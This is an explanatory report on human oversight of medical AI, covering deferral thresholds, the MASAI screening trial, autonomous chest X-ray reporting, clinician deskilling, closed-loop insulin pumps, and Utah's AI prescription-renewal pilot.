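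| Judgment | An experienced doctor sees that the patient's potassium is too high | The recommendation |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The model's information about local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient | The support that the clinician receives |

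Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the system would have to infer the type from patterns in the data and could get it wrong. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject the drug because they are unsure how to start it. A simple model would treat these rejections as evidence that the drug is a poor choice and stop recommending it, even though it reduces hospital admissions. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Patients would lose a good treatment because their clinicians lacked practice, and the alerts that could reveal this gap would eventually disappear.

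Their remedy is to estimate each clinician's capability in each area of medicine and give more weight to the choices of capable ones. Let d be how much better the clinician's alternative is than the recommendation. The probability that she prefers her alternative is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

and κ is her capability, from 0 to 1. With invented values of β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 2, an expert (κ = 1) prefers an alternative that is better by one unit 92% of the time, and a beginner (κ = 0) does so 62% of the time. If the alternative is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse, an expert's override makes the odds about 12 to 1 that it is better. A beginner's override makes them only 1.6 to 1.

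The system has to learn both clinicians' capability and the value of treatments from the same records, which could become circular. If it rates clinicians as more capable when they agree with its current recommendations, it will discount those who have noticed its mistakes. Weighting by capability also doesn't protect against errors that most experts share. Patient outcomes can correct some of these problems, but doctors tend to override the system for unusual patients, whose outcomes would have differed anyway.

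Singh and colleagues also make the value of a treatment depend on how the clinic is paid, because the same referral may earn money under one contract and lose it under another. This may explain clinicians' behaviour accurately. But if a model learned to recommend whatever suited the contract, its recommendations would reflect the payer's reasons, and the patient could not see this on the screen. They developed the proposal while working on a live system at the company Altitude and have yet to report whether its predictions hold.

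Acceptances can also be unreliable training labels. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations, so her agreement carries almost no information. If automation bias makes more clinicians behave like her, the training data will increasingly consist of the model's own advice, approved by doctors. A hospital could have independent reviewers judge a sample of both overrides and acceptances before either reaches the model, as the reviewers in Seoul did. But their limited agreement suggests that many labels would still be wrong.

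## Dividing cases between the AI and the clinician

A clinician can override an output only if the case reaches her. Some AI systems decide some cases themselves and pass the rest to a clinician, so the rule that divides the cases determines which ones she reviews. The rule can be as simple as two cut-offs on a risk score, or software can learn it from past cases.

### Two thresholds and the cost of an error

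Suppose that an AI system gives every scan a risk score s, and its designers have set two thresholds, a and b.

1. If s is below a, the system reports the scan as normal and nobody reads it.
2. If s is above b, the system flags the patient for a further test.
3. If s is between a and b, a clinician reads the scan and decides.

To choose a and b, the designers can compare what each option is likely to cost. Assume that the score is calibrated, so that it equals the patient's probability of disease, p. Let M be the harm of missing the disease, F the harm of an unnecessary referral, and T the cost of the clinician's time for one reading. The clinician detects a share d of the disease she sees and wrongly refers a share f of the healthy patients. The expected costs are:

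- AI clears the patient: p × M
- AI flags the patient: (1 − p) × F
- Clinician reads the scan: p × (1 − d) × M + (1 − p) × f × F + T

Each patient should go wherever the expected cost is lowest. Clearing and reading cost the same at threshold a, and flagging and reading cost the same at threshold b. Solving for p gives:

a = (f × F + T) / (d × M + f × F)

b = ((1 − f) × F − T) / ((1 − f) × F + (1 − d) × M)

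For example, a reading might cost 1 unit, an unnecessary referral 5 and a missed case 200. If the clinician detects 90% of cases and wrongly refers 5% of healthy patients, then a is about 0.7% and b is about 15%.

When both kinds of error are equally bad and the clinician's time costs nothing, this reduces to passing the case on if the clinician is at least as likely as the AI to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives this as the standard rule. Under either rule, human review has no value of its own. If the clinician's time is expensive enough, a rises above b and no patient goes to her.

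### An example with 10,000 patients

Imagine a screening programme in which 200 of 10,000 patients have the disease. The AI sorts them into five groups by score:

| Group | Patients | With disease | Risk | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | AI clears |
| Low | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | AI clears |
| Middle | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | Clinician reads |
| Raised | 1,200 | 60 | 5% | Clinician reads |
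| Highest | 300 | 100 | 33% | AI flags |

The next table keeps the upper threshold where it is and moves the lower one, using the same costs as before.

| Groups that the AI clears | Scans the clinician reads | Disease missed by the AI | Disease missed by the clinician | Unnecessary referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,700 | 0 | 10 | 680 | 15,100 |
| Lowest | 4,700 | 10 | 9 | about 430 | about 10,650 |
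| Lowest and low | 2,700 | 20 | 8 | 331 | 9,955 |
| Lowest, low and middle | 1,200 | 40 | 6 | 257 | 11,685 |

The option in the third row is the cheapest, as the formula predicts. Compared with having the clinician read every scan that the AI doesn't flag, it avoids 7,000 readings and 349 unnecessary referrals, but 18 more patients with the disease get a normal result.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the assumption that a missed case is 200 times as bad as one extra reading by a clinician. If it is 1,000 times as bad, a falls to about 0.14% and the AI should clear nobody. Whoever chooses the threshold is deciding how many missed patients the programme will accept to save clinicians' time, even though the threshold looks like a technical setting.

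### CoDoC and learned deferral

The formula assumes that the clinician is equally good at reading every scan. But she may do better than the AI on scans with some scores and worse on scans with others. Learned deferral estimates these differences from past cases.

Researchers mostly at Google described an influential example, CoDoC, in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues), and then in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. They started from existing diagnostic products that they could not alter. For each past case, they needed only the product's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these they estimated, at every score, how much would be gained by using the clinician's opinion instead of the AI's. CoDoC passes a new case to a clinician if the gain at its score is positive. A weight between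 0 and 1 sets how much detecting disease counts relative to correctly clearing healthy people.

Small datasets make this harder. If a hospital has records of only a few dozen cancers, many thresholds will fit them equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which helped most when there was little data.

The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In the original screening, two readers looked at each mammogram, with a third opinion where needed. This process detected 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the other women. With one choice of settings, CoDoC reached 68.3% and 96.9%, and it would have needed about 0.7 human readings per woman instead of 2.1. It also referred a larger share of the women over 70 to human readers, who were more reliable than the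 AI for that age group, although nobody had given it the women's ages.

On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved only three of five commercial products. For the two strongest, the deferral rule could barely beat the AI alone, even when Dvijotham and colleagues let it learn from the test answers. These products' scores did not pick out any useful group of cases in which the radiologists did better. A hospital may have good reasons to add a clinician to such a system, but it shouldn't expect this kind of deferral to improve accuracy.

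Later systems give the clinician more than the case itself. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, describes a system by Strong and colleagues in which a language model defers uncertain cases to the clinician, along with the main reasons for and against the diagnosis. These reasons could save the clinician time, but the experiments on explanations suggest that they could also sway her.

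### When clinicians behave differently from the training data

A learned rule reflects the clinicians who produced the training data and the conditions in which they worked. CoDoC still improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose opinions were not in its training data. But these readers had given their opinions years earlier, in ordinary screening, so none of them was reading a case knowing that an AI system had been unable to settle it and had passed it on.

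That knowledge seems to matter. Sarah Jabbour, who led the heatmap experiment on biased models, and her colleagues tested it with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure (Jabbour, Fouhey et al., 2025, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*). The clinicians decided on treatment for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD in each patient, at first without AI. One group then saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below are for the predictions that the researchers hid or would have hidden.

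| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped them from causing overtreatment. But clinicians failed to give needed treatment about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. Some may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction to mean that pneumonia was unlikely, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other two conditions. Failures to give needed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience or training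 might therefore help, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

Clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments without AI, and a designer simulating the system would have assumed the same rate after a deferral. The actual rate was 42%. The deferral mechanism used the true diagnoses and so never let a wrong prediction through, but a real one would make mistakes.

The effect may depend on what else people are shown. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested people on wildlife conservation data, where the AI either gave its whole answer or withheld it. Participants did best when they knew the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

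Clinicians' accuracy also changes over the course of a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Suppose that a tired clinician in the invented screening programme detects 60% of disease instead of 90%. The upper threshold should then fall from 15% to about 4.4%, so that the AI flags the raised-risk group directly. A fixed rule would keep sending her those scans, and she would miss 24 of the 60 patients with disease, compared with 6 when she isn't tired.

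To remedy this, Mou and colleagues propose a rule that takes account of the time and of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. Their rule scored 0.836 on AUROC, compared with 0.792 for a standard rule. AUROC measures how well a system ranks patients with a finding above those without it (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real department would probably be smaller.

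An adaptive rule reduces human control because it takes cases away from a clinician whenever it rates her as unreliable. If the AI is also wrong about those cases, nobody is left to notice. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this and want experts to be able to override the rule. They also warn that employers could use the record of each expert's mistakes to monitor staff. Much of the research still does not address the problem. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, excludes changes in expert behaviour from its analysis.

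### MASAI: one reader or two

The best evidence on a working division of labour comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with Transpara, a commercial AI product.

The AI system Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The score therefore determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, but at least one read every mammogram. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, and radiologists were told to look at the image before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

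The trial had safeguards that a hospital could easily leave out. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read mammograms alone, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. When the software failed to analyse one, two radiologists read it as usual.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
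| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last three from the final results in the *Lancet* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which makes it less likely that the AI was merely finding harmless disease.

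Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, after screening missed them. They were the trial's main outcome because they show what happened to women who received a normal result. The AI group had 0.88 times as many as the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is below 1.2, the highest ratio the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the trial showed that the AI-supported process was not unacceptably worse, though not that it prevents interval cancers.

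Radiologists kept real control over how they responded to the AI's alarms. Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite instructions to recall most of them. If they had obeyed the software, far more healthy women would have needed further tests. It is harder to tell how much control they kept when scores were low. The researchers showed them each score to influence their decisions, hoping they would recall fewer healthy women when the risk was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram scored 2 may also look at it less carefully.

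The trial can't separate the effect of dividing the cases from the effect of marking suspicious areas, because the AI group had both. All the radiologists worked at one unit, with one product and one make of mammography machine. Results from elsewhere are consistent with the trial's. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI cut the reading workload by 33.5% in Denmark's programme while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

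### Images that no clinician reads

Normal chest X-rays are an obvious candidate for full automation because hospitals take so many. ChestLink, from the company Oxipit, is designed to write a normal report without a radiologist when it is highly confident that an image shows nothing wrong. In a retrospective study of 1,529 patients in the Copenhagen region, it cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, according to AuntMinnie. That would have spared radiologists only 7.8% of all the examinations.

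Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* puts ChestLink's sensitivity at 99.1% for the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, so the AI would have reported about ten of them as normal. Only about 130 patients would have received an automatic normal report, and roughly one in 13 of these reports would have been wrong, partly because most patients in the study had abnormal X-rays. The same sensitivity would produce a much lower share of wrong reports in a healthier population, such as people sent by their family doctors. The radiologists' original reports missed many more abnormalities than the AI did.

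AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes a later study led by Louis Plesner, which adjusted a product to different levels of caution:

| Abnormal X-rays missed | Normal X-rays cleared |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

In the second row, the AI clears nearly twice as many normal X-rays as in the first, but it has ten times as many misses. In the third, it has twice as many misses as in the second and clears very few additional normal X-rays. Plesner also noted that the AI's mistakes were on average potentially more serious than the radiologists', probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. He wanted a prospective test before hospitals adopted the method widely.

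Hospitals have so far been cautious about using AI autonomously. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) examines software that identifies normal X-rays among those requested by family doctors. Two English hospital trusts had introduced it in 2022 and 2023, but only as decision support.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes, has gone further. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which gives a result without a clinician reading the images. A staff member in a primary care clinic photographs both eyes, and the software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they aren't, the staff member retakes them, and the patient goes to an eye specialist if the new ones aren't good enough either. If the software finds more than mild retinopathy,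 the report recommends referral; otherwise it recommends another screening in 12 months. In the trial that led to authorisation, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, the system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could analyse the photographs of about 96% of participants.

The quality check is a form of deferral that does not depend on the risk score. It keeps the software from giving a confident answer based on a blurred photograph, but it does not catch errors on sharp photographs. The software checks only for retinopathy, whereas a specialist examining the same eye might notice signs of glaucoma. A referral helps only if the patient can get an appointment and goes to it.

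### Control over cases nobody sees

When a system clears a patient by itself, no clinician can correct the result at the time. People can still control the rule that produced it, starting with the thresholds. In the invented programme, the tracing condition for meaningful human control would require a named person to accept responsibility for the 20 missed patients in the cleared groups.

She would also have to reconsider the threshold whenever the software changes, because the same score can then pick out different women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%.

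Random audits test whether the threshold works as intended. A radiologist reads a random sample of the cleared scans, ideally mixed into her ordinary worklist so that she doesn't know the AI has cleared them. But errors are rare, so a small sample may contain none. If the programme audits 5% of its 7,000 cleared patients, the sample of 350 will include on average only one of the 20 with disease, and about 36% of such audits will include none. Even if an audit finds no disease, up to about 0.9% of cleared patients (3/350) could have it, at 95% confidence. That would be 60 missed patients, three times the expected 20.

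A small programme therefore has to combine audit results from many months or read a larger share of the scans. It could concentrate on scans just below the threshold, where disease is more common, but it would then learn little about the AI's most confident mistakes. Audits are also useful if the deferral rule adapts to the clinician. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely passes a clinician cases can't detect that she has recovered from a bad spell, and they suggest occasionally deferring cases to her just to collect this information. Following up patients is the most reliable way to measure missed disease. MASAI did this using interval cancers, but the follow-up took at least two years.

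Patients can also ask for a person to review their scan, provided they know that only the AI has read it. They won't learn this from a letter that says only "your scan was normal". Reported symptoms matter too. In MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 women recalled in the AI group were recalled because of symptoms they had reported, which a radiologist was there to take into account. In an autonomous system, a lump that a woman mentions at her appointment will change nothing unless the designers have made reported symptoms a reason to defer to a clinician. Appeals can't replace audits, because most people who attend screening feel well and would have no reason to question a normal result.

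### Deskilling

Every form of deferral assumes that the clinician can still do the work when a case reaches her. Deskilling is the loss of skill from relying on a machine. The most widely discussed evidence of it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and patients of endoscopists with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

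In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

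The endoscopists' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI.

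If this is right, it also affects the many AI trials that compare endoscopists using AI with the same endoscopists working without it. If using AI has made them worse at working without it, these trials overstate how much AI adds to ordinary practice.

But anything else that changed over those months could also have caused the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The mix of patients may have changed, and busier endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took, which would have helped to test whether endoscopists hurried. The rates fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had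 been high partly by chance.

The results with AI are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. After AI was introduced, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Loss of skill could explain this only if it outweighed the help from the AI. A change in patients or a heavier workload would explain it more easily, because either would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, stayed almost the same at about 0.06 per examination.

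Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, presents that study's long-term data as reassuring. Three months is also a short time for people with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have become less attentive instead, which a hospital could probably reverse more easily.

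A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI during the same months would have removed much of the doubt, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Hospitals could start more simply by keeping some sessions free of AI and recording the results. They could then at least see whether their clinicians' unaided performance is falling before they rely on it for the cases that the AI passes on.

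## Systems that act: limits, approval points and stopping

When a screening programme wrongly clears a patient, an audit or a later appointment may still reveal the error before it does much harm. A pump that gives a patient too much insulin leaves far less time to catch the error. The pump also gives each dose without prior approval, so the overseer's job is to watch what it does and step in if something goes wrong.

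Designers largely determine whether she can step in soon enough. Suppose that a software fault leaves a child's insulin pump running at its fastest permitted rate, 3 units an hour, and that 2 surplus units would be dangerous for him. The pump delivers them in 40 minutes. If the device takes 15 minutes to detect the fault, its alarm takes 10 minutes to wake his mother and she needs 5 minutes to stop the pump, she has 10 minutes to spare. At 6 units an hour, the pump would deliver the same amount in 20 minutes, and she would be 10 minutes too late. Supervision of this kind works only if

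harmful surplus ÷ fastest permitted rate > time to detect + time to notice + time to act

A lower rate limit gives the mother more time, but it also makes the pump slower to treat a genuinely high glucose level.

### One reading, from sensor to dose

Automated insulin delivery is a closed-loop treatment. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, software calculates a dose, a pump delivers it, and later measurements show the effect. Similar devices adjust oxygen, anaesthetics or drugs that raise blood pressure. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) makes non-binding recommendations for all of them. Many closed-loop devices use fixed rules or a mathematical model of the body instead of patterns learned from data, but AI systems that act need much the same safeguards.

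With invented but plausible numbers, one reading might pass through the system like this:

1. A sensor under the skin reports a glucose level of 190 mg/dL. It measures the fluid between cells, where glucose lags behind the blood by several minutes.
2. The software compares the reading with the target of 110. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by about 40, so she needs 80 ÷ 40 = 2 units.
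3. The pump has already delivered 1.2 units that have not yet taken effect. The software subtracts them, which leaves 0.8 units.
4. A limit allows at most 0.25 units every five minutes, so the pump delivers 0.25 units.
5. Five minutes later, the sensor sends a new reading and the process starts again.

Suppose the reading was wrong and her glucose was really 110 mg/dL. Delivering all 0.8 units at once would lower it by an extra 32 mg/dL. The first small dose lowers it by only 10, and if the next reading is correct, the pump gives no more. If the sensor stays stuck at 190, the pump reaches 0.8 units after 15 minutes and then pauses, because the software counts the insulin it has already given. But as her body uses up that insulin, the software will start dosing again. A sensor stuck for hours could therefore cause an overdose, even though each dose is small.

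For this reason, the FDA suggests limiting the amount delivered, how fast that amount changes, and the total over time, including any amount the body has not yet responded to. It also wants the device to notify the user if it has run at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target.

Most of these pumps still rely on the patient to enter when she is about to eat, because insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly to keep up with a meal. If she forgets, the software can respond only after her glucose has started to rise sharply, and the insulin lags behind.

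### When the sensor fails

If the glucose sensor disconnects, the software has nothing to base a dose on, and the insulin pump has to switch to a fallback state. Turning the pump off is the safest choice for a few minutes, but a person with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, and several hours without any can make her dangerously ill. Repeating the last dose is worse if that dose was a response to a high reading. Designers can instead have the pump return to a steady background rate that a clinician has set in advance. This is usually safe for a while, although it doesn't adjust for exercise or illness.

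The FDA describes a similar fallback for a closed-loop drug device whose sensor disconnects. The device alerts the user and continues treatment at a preset level. To take over, the user needs to see why the device switched, how much of the drug it has given, how the patient's vital signs have changed and how to fix the problem. When the user turns the automatic mode back on, the device should prompt them to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, the software would leave those doses out of its total and could exceed its limits.

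The guidance also asks manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the necessary controls and what training they need. If a fallback relies on a user responding, the manufacturer should test whether users can do so. The device should log mode changes and human interventions so that investigators can work out what happened.

### Permitted actions, approval and reversal

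An insulin pump only delivers insulin, so limits on the amount and speed cover most of its possible errors. Software that can order tests, write prescriptions and message patients also needs limits on which actions it may take. Designers then have to decide which permitted actions a person must approve first.

Whether an action needs approval should depend heavily on whether anyone can undo it. A clinician can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it. Nobody can remove injected insulin, but sugar counteracts it. A clot-dissolving drug can cause bleeding in the brain, and the damage may be permanent. It makes sense to ask for approval just before the last point at which someone can still cancel the action without harm. If designers also require approval for every trivial step, clinicians will probably start approving requests without reading them, as they do with drug alerts.

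The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI similarly proposes testing whether systems that act will stop for a human check before irreversible actions, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Needless referrals would also count against a system, so it couldn't pass by sending every patient to the emergency department.

| Control | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
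|---|---|---|
| Restricted set of actions | Actions that nobody meant to allow | A bad choice among the permitted actions |
| Dose and rate limits | A large or sudden error | A small error that continues for hours |
| Approval before a step | An irreversible mistake, if the approver notices it | Approval without reading |
| Alarm | A fault that people overlook | A fault that the device can't detect |
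| Manual takeover | Further treatment by a faulty system | Harm before anyone arrives |
| Fallback state | A sudden loss of treatment | A change in the patient's needs during the fallback |
| Reversal | Lasting harm from some errors | Actions that have no antidote |

### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed protocol

UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Patients inject the insulin themselves, but no clinician approves each dose. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, its maker announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use language models to communicate with patients.

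FDA records confirm that the app combines a conversational interface with a fixed dosing protocol. According to the documents for its clearance on 23 December 2025 (FDA, 2025), a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose, meals, doses and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice, and the software calculates the dose "based solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider". The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also states that later changes must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

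Neither document mentions a language model. In July 2026, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The agency may not consider UpDoc a chatbot, since it describes the product in its paperwork as a drug dose calculator.

Keeping the conversation separate from the calculation limits what a language model can get wrong, but the model can still cause harm. If a patient with a target range of 80 to 130 says "115" and the app records 150, the protocol could raise a dose that should have stayed the same. By default, UpDoc limits each change to 20%, so a 20-unit dose could rise to 24. But the clinician can allow an increase as often as every three days, and three mistaken increases in a row would bring the dose to nearly 35 units. The clinician's maximum dose therefore matters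 more than the 20% limit if an error recurs.

The app is quicker to lower doses than to raise them, which makes sense because low blood glucose can be immediately dangerous. It can lower a dose every day, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

For its FDA application, UpDoc's maker tested the software and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. The FDA found the app substantially equivalent to an older dose calculator. The record therefore shows which limits exist, but not how often patients using the app have dangerously low glucose. Under the agreed plan for future changes, the company can also, without applying again, raise or lower the highest dose a clinician can configure if the new version passes the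 planned tests.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The AI in Utah's pilot has more discretion than UpDoc, because it judges whether a patient should stay on a drug. Doctronic runs it under a January 2026 agreement in which the state waived rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. As Perrone describes the process, a chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about her medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service.

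In Utah's pilot program, Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list of drugs it may renew covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control but no injections. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory tests. But Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board, told Perrone that the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

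According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), Doctronic's AI must pass a case to a doctor if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines, or involves conflicting information, concerning symptoms or possible drug interactions. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review at any time. In January, an Axios reporter requested a refill that was normally eligible, and the system sent her request to a doctor (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026).

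Human control is meant to loosen in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors check renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check only a random sample. Accounts differ on the details. Healthesystems reports that the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000, with a review of every decision. Axios puts the limit for the first phase at 250 prescriptions for each class of drug. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. After seven months, the pilot was still in the first phase.

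Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate for 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, the AI acting alone would therefore have approved about 65 renewals that the first doctor wanted to look into, including about 22 that neither doctor was ready to approve.

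These figures are weak evidence that the AI could work alone. The second doctor looked only at disputed renewals, so this extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. They relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. The pilot did not require access to the patient's health record, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether it should. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone can't show that the tool is safe for independent use.

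A second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, has stricter published thresholds. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions before it can move on, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If the state measured agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both miss the first threshold.

When the AI declined to renew a prescription on clinical grounds, doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would spare patients some unnecessary appointments, but fewer borderline cases would reach a doctor. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside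 testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses.

The dispute is partly about who should have been consulted. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Smith argues that patients' conditions have often changed by the time he sees them again after six months, so an old prescription may no longer be appropriate. The state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that it could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

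The state's answer holds for the first phase, but the board objects mainly to what comes later. Fierce Healthcare reports that the two sides have since set up a joint working group. By October, Utah's experiment had grown to pilots with four companies, and two health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

### Why a stop control can fail

A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it, and a closed-loop device that works well can delay staff in realising that they need to intervene. For example, a patient might be bleeding internally while a device keeps her blood pressure steady by giving more and more of the drug that raises it. The reading on the monitor stays normal, so its alarm doesn't sound. When the device reaches its maximum dose, her pressure collapses, and the nurse has to take over a patient who has been deteriorating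 for an hour.

The FDA warns about this kind of masking. The nurse would get an earlier clue if the display showed the rising dose as well as the steady blood pressure, or if the device warned that it was approaching its limit.

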